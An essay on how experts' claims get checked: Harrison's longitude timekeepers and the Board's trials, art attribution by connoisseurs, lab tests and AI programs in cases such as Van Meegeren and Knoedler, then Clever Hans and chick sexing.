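Longitude is distance east or west of a reference point. The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or one degree every four minutes. Navigators could find the local time from the height of the sun. If they had a clock set to the time at their home port, the difference between the two times gave their longitude. When it is noon on the ship and two o'clock at home, the ship is 30 degrees west of home. If the clock is wrong by two minutes, the calculated longitude is wrong by half a degree, which is 30 geographical miles at the equator.

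In 1714 the British Parliament offered £10,000 for a method that found longitude to within one degree, £15,000 for two-thirds of a degree and £20,000 for half a degree. The test was a voyage from Britain to the West Indies, which took about six weeks. To win the top reward, a clock could gain or lose no more than two minutes on the voyage, or just under three seconds a day.

The clock could run fast or slow as long as the navigator knew its rate, the steady amount it gained or lost each day. If it gained ten seconds a day, the navigator could subtract 300 seconds after 30 days. This correction would be wrong if the rate changed unexpectedly.

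Harrison was a carpenter who had taught himself to make clocks. When he came to London for support, the astronomer Edmond Halley felt unable to judge his work and sent him to a clockmaker, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* In 1736 Harrison took his first sea clock to Lisbon. On the way home he correctly told the officers that they had mistaken one headland for another and were 60 miles off course. This became part of his reputation, but the clock's performance on the way out did not. History Today's *Longitude* reports that the clock had reached Lisbon with a very large error, which nobody mentioned at the time.

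The officials and scientists in charge of the rewards, the Commissioners of Longitude (later known as the Board of Longitude), were patient with Harrison. Cambridge Digital Library's *Papers of the Board of Longitude* describes more than two decades of open collaboration, and Oikofuge's *Two Books About Longitude* puts his interim payments at £3,250 over 24 years. By 1760 Harrison had abandoned large clocks for his fourth timekeeper, H4, which looked like an oversized pocket watch.

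### The watch passes

Harrison's son William took H4 to Jamaica in 1761. On the way, the captain offered to bet five to one that the watch was wrong, but William held to his prediction, and they sighted Madeira the next morning. Gould (1995), in *Longitude and Chronometers of the 18th Century*, gives the error on arrival in Jamaica as five seconds, after allowing for the watch's declared rate.

To judge the watch, however, the Board needed to know the true difference in longitude between Portsmouth and Jamaica. It had three people calculate this from astronomical observations, then decided that the experiments had "not been sufficient", granted Harrison £2,500 and ordered another voyage. Harrison complained in *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767) that the Board would not let him see the calculations or name someone to check them. When he saw them three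 years later, he thought two were inconclusive and the third showed that he had won.

For the second trial, the Board sent the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne ahead to Barbados to measure the island's longitude from the moons of Jupiter. Observers everywhere see one of these moons disappear into Jupiter's shadow at the same moment, so they can use the event to compare their local times. William Harrison arrived with H4 in May 1764. According to Gould, the watch was wrong by 38.4 seconds after seven weeks, or 9.6 geographical miles. That was about a third of the error allowed for the £20,000 reward.

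HPDST's *Second Trial of John Harrison's H.4 to the West Indies* (1966) reports that the astronomers' longitude for Barbados, which was used to judge the watch, was itself 8.77 miles from the modern value, nearly as far out as the watch appeared to be. This could have changed the watch's exact score, but it would still have passed, because even if both errors had been in the same direction, they would have added up to less than 20 miles, and the limit was 30.

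### One watch, two voyages

In February 1765 the Board accepted that H4 had kept time within the strictest limit. It recommended that Harrison receive half of the £20,000 once he had explained the watch, and the other half, less earlier payments, once there was proof that other makers could produce similar watches. Parliament made these terms law in May.

The Harrisons considered this a breach of faith. Before the Barbados voyage, William had asked for a written promise that success would bring the reward without further conditions. Lord Sandwich, then president of the Board, told him this would be "mere Tautology". The Board now relied on its power under the 1714 Act to judge whether a method was practicable. Harrison asked why Parliament had specified a trial at all if the Commissioners could add others whenever they liked.

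Harrison may well have been right about what Parliament had promised, but the Board still had good reasons for doubt. If each voyage counts only as a pass or a fail, the exact version of the rule of three shows that two successes leave open a failure rate as high as 78%, although the errors were so far inside the limit that luck is an unlikely explanation. The harder problem was that both voyages had tested the same watch. Harrison was over seventy, and he might have made an exceptional object that nobody else could reproduce. The navy needed a method that would work on many ships after his death.

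The first new demand was that Harrison explain H4 on oath. He complained that the Board would not say what the wording of the oath meant. In August 1765 he took H4 apart at his house in London in front of Maskelyne, three watchmakers, two clergymen who knew astronomy, and an instrument maker. On 22 August all seven witnesses certified that he had answered every question to their satisfaction and that his drawings matched the parts.

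Stanley (2024), in *The Principles of Mr. Harrison's Time-keeper*, transcribes Maskelyne's notes and Harrison's own description. In an ordinary watch, the force on the balance, the swinging wheel that measures time, varies as the mainspring runs down. H4's mainspring rewound a much smaller spring eight times a minute, and this small spring drove the balance with an almost constant force. A strip of brass riveted to steel corrected for temperature. Brass expands more than steel, so the strip bent as the temperature changed, which shortened or lengthened the working part of the balance spring. Harrison wrote that the watch therefore went "from Principle, and not from Chance".

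This answered the suspicion of luck, because it gave engineers a reason to expect the same performance again. But someone can hear how a machine works and still be unable to build it. Harrison adjusted the metal strip by trial. He compared how the watch ran in the cold and near a fire, then rubbed the metal thinner if the correction was too weak. He had also shaped tiny diamond parts to precise curves, and Stanley notes that apparently nobody knows how.

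Harrison also lost his secret through the disclosure. He had hoped to claim rewards from foreign governments, and the Board had promised that everyone present would keep quiet. According to Harrison, one witness published an account in the newspapers within a month, and the Board later published Harrison's drawings without paying the second half of the reward.

### Ten months at Greenwich

In May 1766 the Board sent H4 to the Royal Observatory at Greenwich, where Maskelyne, by then Astronomer Royal, compared it with the observatory's clock for ten months. He concluded that the watch could not be relied on to find longitude within one degree on a six-week voyage, or within half a degree for more than a fortnight, and that it did worse in freezing weather. He still called it a useful and valuable invention, especially if navigators also observed the moon.

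Harrison's main objection was that Maskelyne had not corrected for the watch's rate. Between 6 July and 17 August the watch gained 11 minutes and 50 seconds, or about 16.9 seconds a day. Uncorrected, this is an error of almost three degrees of longitude, but a navigator who already knew the rate would have subtracted nearly all of it. Harrison had changed the rate in an experiment after the disclosure. He said he had told several friends and Commissioners that the watch was running 18 or 19 seconds a day fast, but his son did not give the Board a figure when he handed over the watch, because nobody asked.

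Harrison claimed that, with the right correction, the watch met the limit in every six-week period except those when there was severe frost or the watch was in an unsuitable position. He did not print the calculations. He also took the rate from the same months he was defending, whereas a navigator has to settle on a rate before leaving port. By Harrison's own description, Maskelyne left out the rate only for the first six weeks and then compared each period with the one before it, which is closer to what a navigator could do. Harrison's objection is therefore right about the first period but doesn't fully answer the later results.

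He also said that Maskelyne had tested the watch outside the conditions it was built for. It sat in a glass-topped box at a south-east window, while the thermometer was in a shady part of the room, so nobody knew how hot the watch became in the sun. Harrison had never tested it at freezing point because he believed the space between a ship's decks never got that cold. Maskelyne also ran it in vertical positions that it would never take at sea. He admitted this and said he was testing whether the workmanship lived up to Harrison's stated principles. That was reasonable to investigate, but a poor result in those positions was no reason to distrust the watch on a ship. The cold mattered more, since the navy would soon send ships towards the Antarctic.

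Harrison's last complaint was about the examiner, Maskelyne, who had worked on the main rival to the watch, the lunar-distance method, which finds the time from the moon's position relative to the sun or stars. Harrison accused him of having a financial interest in it. The Board had tried to prevent tampering by putting two locks on the watch's box and giving one key to retired naval officers from Greenwich Hospital. But Maskelyne alone had the key to the clock he was comparing the watch with, and altering the clock would make the watch appear wrong. Harrison added that some of the officers could barely climb the hill, and that a bent nail would open the locks.

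None of this shows that Maskelyne cheated. Harrison had £10,000 at stake, so he was hardly impartial either, and Stanley finds Maskelyne's notes on the disclosure perfectly fair. Maskelyne also published his daily readings, so a hostile reader could recalculate the results. Still, the Board could have avoided much of the suspicion by giving the clock to someone else. From 1765 the minutes of its meetings often relied on Maskelyne's notes, according to Cambridge Digital Library, so they are not independent of him either.

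### A second maker

In April 1767 the Board told Harrison that it would test the further watches it wanted from him for ten months with Maskelyne and then for two months at sea. Harrison replied that this could only prove that someone who had made one machine could make another like it. He was right, and a copy made by somebody else would be much more informative.

The Board had already ordered a copy of H4. In 1766 it agreed to pay the watchmaker Larcum Kendall, who had attended the disclosure, £450 to make it. Royal Museums Greenwich says that Kendall promised a "part for part" copy but had little faith in the design and would not guarantee its performance. Harrison thought this made the contract too easy, but it also meant that Kendall had no reason to exaggerate the design's merits. Kendall finished the watch, now called K1, in 1769 and spent another nine months adjusting it. A committee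 took both watches apart and found that they matched in all essentials. William Harrison admitted that some of Kendall's workmanship was better than his father's.

Inspecting the parts of the watch K1 could not show that it would keep time at sea. In July 1772 James Cook took it on his second voyage to the Pacific, along with three watches of a different design by John Arnold. Wise (2015) reports in *Prior to Cook's second voyage* that the captain, the first lieutenant and the astronomer each had a key to the box, and all three had to be there when someone wound the watch. This was a better safeguard than the one at Greenwich, because an astronomer could not open the box alone.

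K1 kept good time in both tropical heat and Antarctic cold, and did better than Arnold's watches, which suggests that the voyage was a demanding test. Ships looking for a small island usually reached its latitude well to the east or west of it, then followed that latitude until they saw land. In May 1775 Cook trusted K1 enough to sail straight for St Helena, and he found it.

Over three years, the watch was not accurate enough to use alone. It fell 8 minutes and 34.5 seconds behind its expected time in one period of about five months, an error of more than two degrees of longitude. At an even rate, that would be about 140 seconds in six weeks, slightly more than the 1714 Act allowed for the top reward. The astronomers measured K1's rate again whenever the ships stayed long enough in one place, and Cook mentioned when praising the watch that he occasionally corrected it by the moon. Schaffer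 (2014) points out in *Chronometers, charts, charisma* that sailors often treated clocks and lunar observations as complementary methods. Maskelyne had recommended the same approach in the report that so angered Harrison.

K1 showed that H4's success did not depend on some peculiarity of that one watch or on Harrison making every part himself, which more voyages with H4 could not have shown. With Harrison's explanation and the original watch to work from, another skilled maker could produce a watch that performed well at sea. The makers of Fogbank had the original instructions and still left out something essential. A working copy is the most direct evidence that nothing essential is missing. But K1 was only one copy, and Kendall was unusually well prepared to make it. Royal Museums Greenwich says he may even have helped to make H4. His success therefore did not show that an ordinary watchmaker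 could build such a watch from the published drawings.

In 1772 King George III had Harrison's fifth timekeeper tested at his own observatory, where its total error after ten weeks was 4½ seconds. The Board ignored the test because it was unofficial, so Harrison petitioned Parliament. Parliament settled the dispute in 1773, two years before Cook brought K1 home. Harrison received generous compensation, though less than he believed he was owed.

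The Board was right to worry about practicability. Harrison had predicted that watches like his would cost about £100 within a few years, but Kendall's copy had cost £500, including a £50 bonus. The Board then asked Kendall for a simpler, cheaper design, which Royal Museums Greenwich's *K2* describes. Marine timekeepers became common only in the early nineteenth century, after other makers had simplified them further and made them cheaper.

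## Art attribution by eye, 1870s to 2026

People who buy an old painting may never discover who painted it, whereas a captain with a faulty timekeeper would discover the error when he reached land. Buyers have relied largely on connoisseurs, experts who claim to recognise an artist's work on sight after years of studying it. The Art Newspaper describes this skill as an ability to perceive the "rightness" of a work. British and American courts give great weight to connoisseurship, provenance (the work's ownership history) and scientific tests, although few decisions have relied on the tests.

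Connoisseurs often cannot say what they are responding to, so outsiders have little reasoning to examine. Their attributions are also hard to check, because many artists left no complete record of what they painted. Much of the evidence about connoisseurs' accuracy therefore comes from scandals that a confession or laboratory test eventually settled, which show that experts can be badly wrong but not how often they are.

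### Ears and fingernails

Giovanni Morelli, an Italian who had studied anatomy and qualified as a doctor, tried to make recognizing a painter's work methodical. Writing under a Russian pseudonym from the 1870s, he urged critics to compare small anatomical details. Examples in History Today's *The Birth of Giovanni Morelli* include Raphael's ears, Botticelli's fingernails and the base of the thumb in Titian. Morelli thought painters drew such details out of habit, while copyists concentrated on the parts that people notice. Sigmund Freud admired the method, and *The Method of Morelli and Its Relation to Freudian Psychoanalysis* quotes him on the "unconsidered trifles which the copyist neglects to imitate".

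Morelli's method of comparing details such as earlobes let others check part of the judgement, since two people can look at the same earlobe and argue about it. But critics can learn how Raphael painted ears only from paintings they already accept as his, and if some of those are by other people, the standard is wrong. A pupil may also have learned to draw ears from the master, and forgers could read Morelli's list of details once he had published it.

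Morelli reattributed hundreds of works, 46 of them in one Dresden gallery. Those numbers count his disagreements with earlier cataloguers, whether or not he was right. A fair test would compare his attributions with contracts or payment records discovered later, which he could not have seen.

### A jury and a "dead" eye

Harry Hahn and his wife Andrée owned a picture that they believed was Leonardo da Vinci's *La Belle Ferronnière*. The Louvre had another version. In 1920, while the Hahns were negotiating to sell theirs to the Kansas City Art Institute, a newspaper reported that the art dealer Sir Joseph Duveen had dismissed it as a copy or a fake. Brewer recounts in *The Lure of Leonardo* that the Hahns sued Duveen for slander of title, a false statement that makes property harder to sell. According to The Art Newspaper (2009), Duveen had condemned the picture without seeing it.

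At the 1929 trial in New York, Duveen relied mainly on his trained eye. Time's *Art* reports him calling a painted eye in the Hahn picture "very dead", which he thought no eye by Leonardo could be. The jurors could look at the same eye but could not check his judgment, because they had not spent decades looking at Leonardos and he could not turn his impression into an argument they could follow.

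The X-rays were easier to use. According to a Getty article, they revealed corrections in the Louvre version that anyone in the courtroom could see. Painters often make such changes as they work out a composition, but copyists have less reason to because they follow a finished design. Technical methods of authentication helped Duveen's defence, although he did not believe in them. According to Quimbee's *Hahn v. Duveen*, the Hahns used their own X-ray evidence to argue that their picture had been cut down and partly repainted, which would match a 1709 catalogue description.

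After 14 hours the jurors could not agree, and indicated that they distrusted connoisseurs. The judge, William Harman Black, ordered a retrial, but Duveen settled for $60,000. Art History News' *How do you turn a copy of a Leonardo into 'a Leonardo'?* quotes a claim that Black ruled the connoisseurs' evidence inadmissible. The claim is doubtful because the jury had heard so much of that evidence. The court had no figures for how often such experts were right, and American judges did not routinely ask for error rates until the 1990s.

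Duveen was probably right that the picture was not by Leonardo. Several Paris dealers, who had no stake in the later lawsuit, had already told Andrée Hahn's aunt that it was worthless. In 2010 Sotheby's sold it for $1.5 million as the work of a follower of Leonardo, according to Georgetown Frame Shoppe's *Ruling on Artistic Authenticity*. But this is weak evidence that Duveen had a good eye, because genuine Leonardos are so rare that someone who rejected every supposed one would usually be right.

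### Bredius and the false Vermeer

In 1937 the Dutch art historian Abraham Bredius mistook *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, by the living Dutch painter Han van Meegeren, for a Vermeer. He examined the painting for two days, certified it and announced the discovery in the *Burlington Magazine*. Praxis' *Hans van Meegerens samlede falsknerier* reports that the Rembrandt Society then bought it for 520,000 guilders and gave it to the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam.

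Van Meegeren went on to sell more "Vermeers", and at least one curator had doubts. CODART, a network of museum curators, describes a diary in which Willy Auping wrote disparagingly of *The Washing of the Feet*, for which the Rijksmuseum had paid 1.3 million guilders. The diary came to light only decades later, so Auping's correct judgement affected neither his reputation nor Bredius's at the time.

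Dutch investigators traced a "Vermeer" in Hermann Göring's possession to Van Meegeren and arrested him on 29 May 1945 for collaborating with the enemy, not for forgery. According to *The Van Meegeren Art Forgeries*, he announced on 12 July that he had made the painting himself. He had an obvious motive to lie, since selling a fake to Göring was a lesser offence than selling a national treasure.

To support his confession, Van Meegeren painted another "Vermeer", *Jesus Among the Doctors*, under police guard. Essential Vermeer, a website about the painter, says that Van Meegeren used the same materials and techniques as for his other forgeries. Like a guild masterpiece, the painting showed what he could do while being watched. It made his story more believable but could not prove that he had painted the *Emmaus*, because a good imitator could have painted a new picture in Vermeer's style even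 if the *Emmaus* was genuine. The Belgian expert Jean Decoen made essentially this argument, insisting that the *Emmaus* and a *Last Supper* were genuine and that Van Meegeren was falsely claiming credit for them. According to Praxis, the owner of the *Last Supper* was paying Decoen.

The court also appointed a committee under the chemist Paul Coremans. In a genuine old painting, the cracks on the surface match those in an X-ray. RKD Studies' *Counting Vermeer* reports that the suspect pictures had many more cracks on the surface than the X-rays showed. The faces in these pictures also had much less contrast between light and dark in X-rays than the face in *Girl with a Pearl Earring*.

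Van Meegeren had prepared for the tests he knew about. He scraped the paint off cheap old pictures to get old canvas, and mostly tried to use pigments that Vermeer would have had. Old paint is hard and almost impossible to dissolve, so he mixed a chemical into his own and baked the finished picture. Keisch (1970) explains in *The Mysterious Box* that baking turned the chemical into Bakelite, an early plastic. This made the paint hard enough, but the committee found the Bakelite, which did not exist in the seventeenth century. They also found cobalt blue, a modern pigment, in some of the pictures.

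### Dating the white lead

Two decades later, chemists developed a test that Van Meegeren could not have prepared for. The test relies on white lead, a pigment artists have used for more than 2,000 years. Lead ore contains traces of uranium, which decays through a series of other elements. One is radium-226, which has a half-life of about 1,600 years, meaning that half of its atoms decay in that time. Lead-210 comes later in the series and has a half-life of only 22 years. In the ore, the decay of radium replaces lead-210 as fast as it decays, so the two are equally radioactive.

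Smelting removes most of the radium, but the lead-210 stays with the ordinary lead. With little radium left to replace it, the lead-210 decays until its radioactivity has fallen to the level of the remaining radium. The two levels are therefore equal again in paint that is centuries old, while in recent paint the lead-210 level is usually much higher.

If *P* is the radioactivity of the lead-210 and *R* that of the radium, which barely changes over a few centuries, then after *t* years

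*P*(*t*) − *R* = (*P*(0) − *R*) × 2^(−*t*/22).

Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967) describe a hypothetical painting with a lead-210 reading of 2.0 disintegrations per minute per gram of lead and a radium reading of 0.1, an excess of 1.9. If the paint dated from 1615, 16 half-lives before 1967, the original excess would have been 1.9 × 2^16, or about 125,000. The highest starting values they calculated from real samples were between 100 and 200, so the paint could not date from 1615. If it dated from 1923, the original excess would have been 7.6, an ordinary value.

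They also tested the method on samples of known date. The two readings were essentially equal in ten samples of artists' white lead from the eighteenth century or earlier, but not in any later sample. The starting amounts varied too much to calculate a painting's exact age. Impurities could also distort the readings. Mixing in 10% gypsum, a common ingredient of the layer beneath the paint, cut the measured radium to about a quarter of its true value, which could make old paint look new. Some natural mineral pigments could make new paint look old.

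Keisch reports that chemists applied the test to several pictures believed to be by Van Meegeren, including the best of them, and found that none of the paint was more than 30 or 40 years old. This ruled out Vermeer as the painter but did not by itself show that Van Meegeren was. Together with Van Meegeren's confession and the painting he made under guard, the result made Decoen's theory hard to defend.

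### Thirty-two paintings at Knoedler

Between 1994 and 2009 Glafira Rosales, a Long Island dealer, sold two New York galleries previously unknown works supposedly by Jackson Pollock, Mark Rothko and other famous modern artists. A painter in Queens had made them. Dusseau, in *New York art dealer Glafira Rosales pleads guilty to hawking fake Pollocks*, puts the number of works at 63. The galleries paid about $33.2 million and resold them for more than $80 million, according to *Art Dealer Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

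Knoedler, a gallery founded in 1846, sold 32 of the fakes. Two of its customers sued, and the judge set out the prices in *De Sole et al v. Knoedler Gallery, LLC et al* (Gardephe, 2015). Domenico and Eleanore De Sole paid $8.3 million for a "Rothko", and another buyer paid $15.3 million for a "Pollock". Knoedler had bought each from Rosales for $950,000, which was suspiciously low for a masterpiece.

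The gallery's president, Ann Freedman, gave the De Soles a list of eleven experts who she said had viewed the painting. Eleanore De Sole took this to mean they thought it was genuine. Nearly all of them later testified that they did not authenticate works of art, and many said Freedman had never asked them to. Gilbert (2016) reports in *Rothko specialist and son testify they never authenticated fake painting* that the Rothko specialist David Anfam had not seen the painting. Freedman sent him a photographic transparency more than a year after the sale. Rothko's son Christopher told her the picture was "beautiful" but said no more, because he did not want to end up in court.

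Some experts were fooled. Stephen Polcari, an art historian, testified that the quality of Rosales's paintings had convinced him. According to Artnet News' *Ab Ex Scholar Hired by Knoedler Gallery*, Knoedler had paid him $3,000 for ten essays about them, and he admitted on the stand that he often could not tell one Rothko from another. Dana Cranmer, a conservator who had worked for the Mark Rothko Foundation, examined the De Soles' picture and did not think it was a forgery.

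Other people were suspicious on sight. Richard Diebenkorn's family told Freedman in 1994 and 1995 that at least two of five supposed Diebenkorns did not appear authentic. Jack Flam, whose foundation maintains the catalogue of Robert Motherwell's works, doubted the "Motherwells" in 2007 for unusually specific reasons. The Art Newspaper (2016) reports that he thought the signatures too consistent, and that one picture had a title on the back that Motherwell had never used. Flam also noticed that one support had warped while the paint on it was pristine, and that whites supposedly 50 years old had not yellowed.

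Knoedler then hired the conservator James Martin to test two "Motherwells" dated 1953 and 1955. He found pigments that did not exist until ten years later, and marks that suggested someone had used an electric sander. A researcher working for the gallery asked him to delete these findings and write that "no conclusions can be drawn". Martin refused, according to Gilbert's *Knoedler asked forensic conservator to revise 'negative' report* (2016).

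Martin eventually analysed 16 of Rosales's paintings. Artnet News' *Conservator Found Rothko Painting in Knoedler Trial to Be a 'Deliberate Fake'* reports that 14 contained materials wrong for their supposed dates, so a materials test alone would have missed two known fakes. He also found other signs of forgery, including older paintings underneath nine of the works and the signature "Pollok" on one "Pollock", a misspelling anyone could have noticed.

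Rosales pleaded guilty in 2013. Freedman has always maintained her innocence, and the De Soles settled their case in 2016 before a jury could decide whether she had known the pictures were fake. Freedman had bought some of Rosales's pictures for herself, but Gardephe held that this did not prove her sincerity, because she used the purchases to promote the works and might have seen them as a good investment.

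### Why connoisseurs lack track records

Fakes that nobody detects are left out of a connoisseur's known mistakes. Suppose a connoisseur approves 200 paintings, 20 of which are fake, and laboratories later test ten of the 200 at random. On average, they will find one fake. The connoisseur will seem to have made one mistake in 200, or 0.5%, when the true rate is 10%. Mistaken rejections are even less likely to be discovered, because a rejected painting is worth less and its owner may not want to spend more on it.

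Cheaper works probably receive less scrutiny. In April 2026 a father and daughter pleaded guilty to defrauding buyers, including prominent New York auction houses, of at least $2 million. Prosecutors say they tried to sell at least 200 fakes. Fortune's *Father daughter duo duped New York City art world* (2026) reports that one man found the provenance of a supposed Andrew Wyeth "a little fuzzy" but accepted it for sale because the seller seemed credible. He expected it to fetch $20,000 to $30,000, which would hardly pay for months of research.

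Sellers can also choose their experts. Suppose each expert has a 20% chance of accepting a fake, independently of the others. A seller who shows it to ten experts has an 89% chance of finding at least one who approves. If buyers hear only from that expert, they learn almost nothing. They would need to know how many experts saw the picture and what each one said, much as Collins wanted laboratories to publish their failed attempts.

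Lawsuits discourage experts from giving opinions at all. The Art Newspaper reports that the Andy Warhol Foundation spent $7 million on one case and then closed its authentication service. According to the Center for Art Law's *New Tools for Old Problems*, several other artists' foundations stopped authenticating works after that case. Liability is supposed to make experts careful, but it can also punish those who are right, such as Duveen, who paid $60,000 over an opinion that the art market still accepts.

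None of these episodes was a controlled test of connoisseurs' accuracy. A proper test would show experts a mixture of documented originals, period copies and known forgeries without telling them how many there were of each, and count both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. It would have to exclude famous works, which experts might remember from catalogues. The closest thing in the Knoedler case was a 2003 review of a green "Pollock" that later proved to be fake. Some specialists accepted it, while others were strongly against it. One painting and a small group of experts are too few for a useful estimate of how often connoisseurs are wrong.

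### Evidence that does not depend on the eye

A thorough investigation undid the sale of the green "Pollock". The buyer had agreed to pay $2 million only if the International Foundation for Art Research (IFAR) reviewed it favourably. IFAR consulted specialists, searched archives and analysed the materials. It found no sign that the artist Alfonso Ossorio had helped a collector to acquire the painting, as Knoedler claimed. It also found "disturbing" differences between the painting's materials and those in a known Pollock of the same year. IFAR declined to support the attribution, and Knoedler refunded the money. Knoedler then replaced Ossorio with the dealer David Herbert in its account of the provenance, and continued to sell Rosales's pictures until 2008.

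IFAR did not need to prove who had forged the painting. Provenance research can show that the supposed owner never had the work, and a pigment can rule out a date. Neither check requires a feel for Pollock's style. Independent opinions also helped, since IFAR, the Diebenkorn family and Flam earned no commission on the sales. But a family or foundation that owns an artist's works can be independent of the seller without being impartial, since it may benefit from keeping other works by that artist off the market.

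Materials tests are much better at refuting an attribution than at proving one. A painting whose pigments were all available in 1660 could be by Vermeer, a pupil, any other painter of the time, or a careful forger who used old white lead. Radiocarbon dating, a later method, can expose some modern forgeries because nuclear tests raised carbon-14 levels in the atmosphere, as Smithsonian Magazine's *Cold War Nuclear Bomb Tests Helping Researchers Identify Art Forgeries* explains. It too can show that a painting is recent, but not who made it.

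Even pigment evidence that seems decisive may not end a dispute over attribution. In 2016 Sotheby's refunded an American collector who had paid $11.75 million for a portrait sold as a Frans Hals, after Martin's team reported two modern pigments in the paint. The Art Newspaper's *Court case over modern forgery Frans Hals concludes* reports that Mark Weiss, the dealer behind the original sale, still maintained that Hals painted it.

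### Two programs look at a Madonna

Attribution by computer has some of the same problems. The de Brécy Tondo is a round painting of the Virgin and Child that some people believe is by Raphael. In early 2023, researchers at the universities of Bradford and Nottingham used facial recognition to compare it with Raphael's Sistine Madonna in Dresden. They found 97% similarity between the women and 86% between the children, according to the art news site Abir Pothi. The researchers concluded that the same artist had very probably painted both, a claim that many art historians reject, according to Scientific American's *Mystery Portrait May Be a Raphael, Artificial Intelligence Suggests*. The Swiss company Art Recognition then ran its own program on the Tondo. Art Recognition's *Raphael* reports an 85% probability that the painting is not by Raphael.

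These percentages measure different things. A similarity of 97% means that the faces were very alike by the program's measure, not that there was a 97% chance that Raphael painted both. Engineers design facial recognition to identify the same person despite differences between images, so paintings of the same face by two artists might also score highly. The founder of Art Recognition, a competitor, put this objection to Hassan Ugail, the lead scientist at Bradford, in an opinion article in Artnet News. He accepted that it had some merit, and said his group had not tested Madonnas by other artists or known copies. The missing test matters even though a competitor raised the objection.

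Suppose, for example, that 90% of Raphael's Madonnas would score at least 97%, but so would 60% of other artists' copies. A high score would then be only one and a half times as likely for a Raphael as for a copy. If the Tondo had a 10% chance of being a Raphael beforehand, its score would raise that chance to only about 14%. If just 1% of copies scored that high, the same score would raise it to about 91%. Without tests on copies, nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth.

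Art Recognition's 85% also needs checking. Developers usually test such a program by holding back some paintings of known authorship during training and counting its errors on them. The result depends heavily on which paintings they choose. A program that can tell Raphael from unrelated artists may still fail on a good copy or a picture by one of his assistants. The labels usually come from catalogues, so the program may also learn the connoisseurs' mistakes and be scored as correct for repeating them.

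The Art Newspaper (2023) reports that Ugail cites an academic paper on facial features in art, while Carina Popovici of Art Recognition cites *Art authentication with vision transformers*, a paper the company produced with Eric Postma of Tilburg University. A method's results on the test paintings in a paper may not predict its accuracy on a disputed work with an unusual history. A critic named Hecker told KTVZ that researchers cannot replicate commercial systems' results without full access to the companies' models and data. Art Recognition's customers often include owners who hope to sell, and these owners can choose which program to consult and perhaps which result to publish.

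Programs are easier than connoisseurs to test on known forgeries. An expert who followed the Knoedler trial already knows which paintings were fake, but developers can keep those paintings out of a program's training data and then see how many it identifies. The test would also need genuine works by the same artists, photographed in the same way, so that the program could not pick out the fakes from differences in the photography.

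## A horse, chick sexers and detection dogs, 1904 to 2013

In 1904 a horse in Berlin seemed to do arithmetic, but he was getting the answers from something other than the numbers, much as a program might pick out forgeries by differences in how they were photographed. The horse could not explain his method. Chick sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into males and females, often cannot say what they saw, and a drug-detection dog can only signal that it has smelled something, so people who relied on any of them had to judge by results.

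### The horse in the courtyard

Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, spent four years teaching his horse Hans with wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the daily shows, in which Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot. When asked to add 2/5 and 1/2, he tapped nine and then ten, for 9/10. He also seemed to read German, tell the time and know the calendar. Von Osten charged no fee, and Hans sometimes answered strangers when von Osten was away, so simple fraud seemed unlikely.

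In September 1904 thirteen men, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, checked whether von Osten was using tricks to guide his horse, Hans. Some watched von Osten's head or eyes while others watched his hands. They found no tricks, and their statement also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many people wrongly took this to mean that Hans could think.

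Carl Stumpf, a psychologist who had signed the statement, then began a longer investigation, in which his colleague Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. Pfungst first compared how Hans did when the questioner knew the answer with how he did when nobody present knew it. In the reading tests, he showed Hans number cards that no person could see. In the addition tests, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the total. Pfungst mixed these tests with ones where the questioner knew the answer, so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired horse.

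| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Von Osten explained such failures by saying that Hans could tell when a questioner did not know the answer and lost respect for him. The next experiment dealt with this objection, because the questioner knew every answer but Hans wore large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not, so he needed to see someone who knew the answer. Some popular accounts, such as Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, give 89% and 6% as the scores when von Osten did and did not know the answer.

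An earlier version of this experiment had nearly given the wrong result. Von Osten's first blinders were too small, and Hans kept trying to look round them. In 39 of 108 tests, Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen the questioner, and Hans got 72% of those right. If they were counted as tests in which Hans could not see the questioner, as von Osten counted them, Hans would have been right in about 53% of such tests, far too often for luck.

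Pfungst discovered the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly to look at the horse's hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten relaxed, his head jerked upwards, and Hans stopped. Pfungst later estimated from laboratory measurements that the jerk was at most a fifth of a millimetre. He made the movements on purpose to confirm that they controlled the tapping. He asked for 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. Bending down to write a note was enough to start the horse tapping.

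The questioners did not know they were giving signals. In the laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's place, tapping with his hand while 25 people in turn concentrated on a number. All but two made the same kind of movement, and none of them worked out what he was watching for. Even people who knew about the movement found it very hard to stop making it.

Hans's real skill was therefore reading people. He noticed movements that a circus manager had looked for and missed. The public shows tested this skill well, but everyone mistook it for arithmetic because the questions were about arithmetic. Von Osten was probably as deceived as his audience. When Hans first failed with the blinders on, von Osten flew into a rage at the horse, but by the next day he believed in him again. He later forbade further experiments and went on showing Hans to the public.

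### Sorting a thousand chicks an hour

Hatcheries can check their experts more easily because a chick's sex does not depend on what anyone in the room believes. Sorting chicks is difficult because a male's reproductive organs are inside its body, as Jacob explains in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*. Poultry owners used to wait five or six weeks for adult feathers to show which birds were male, and egg producers had to feed the unwanted males until then. People first found visible differences in day-old chicks in the 1920s, according to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002). The Zen-Nippon Chick Sexing School in Japan then taught the method in two-year courses.

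Expert chick sexers sort 800 to 1,200 chicks an hour by looking at each one's vent, the opening under its tail. The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It’s Sexy Friday* puts their accuracy at more than 98%. Horsey quotes a sexer whose colleague said of one chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

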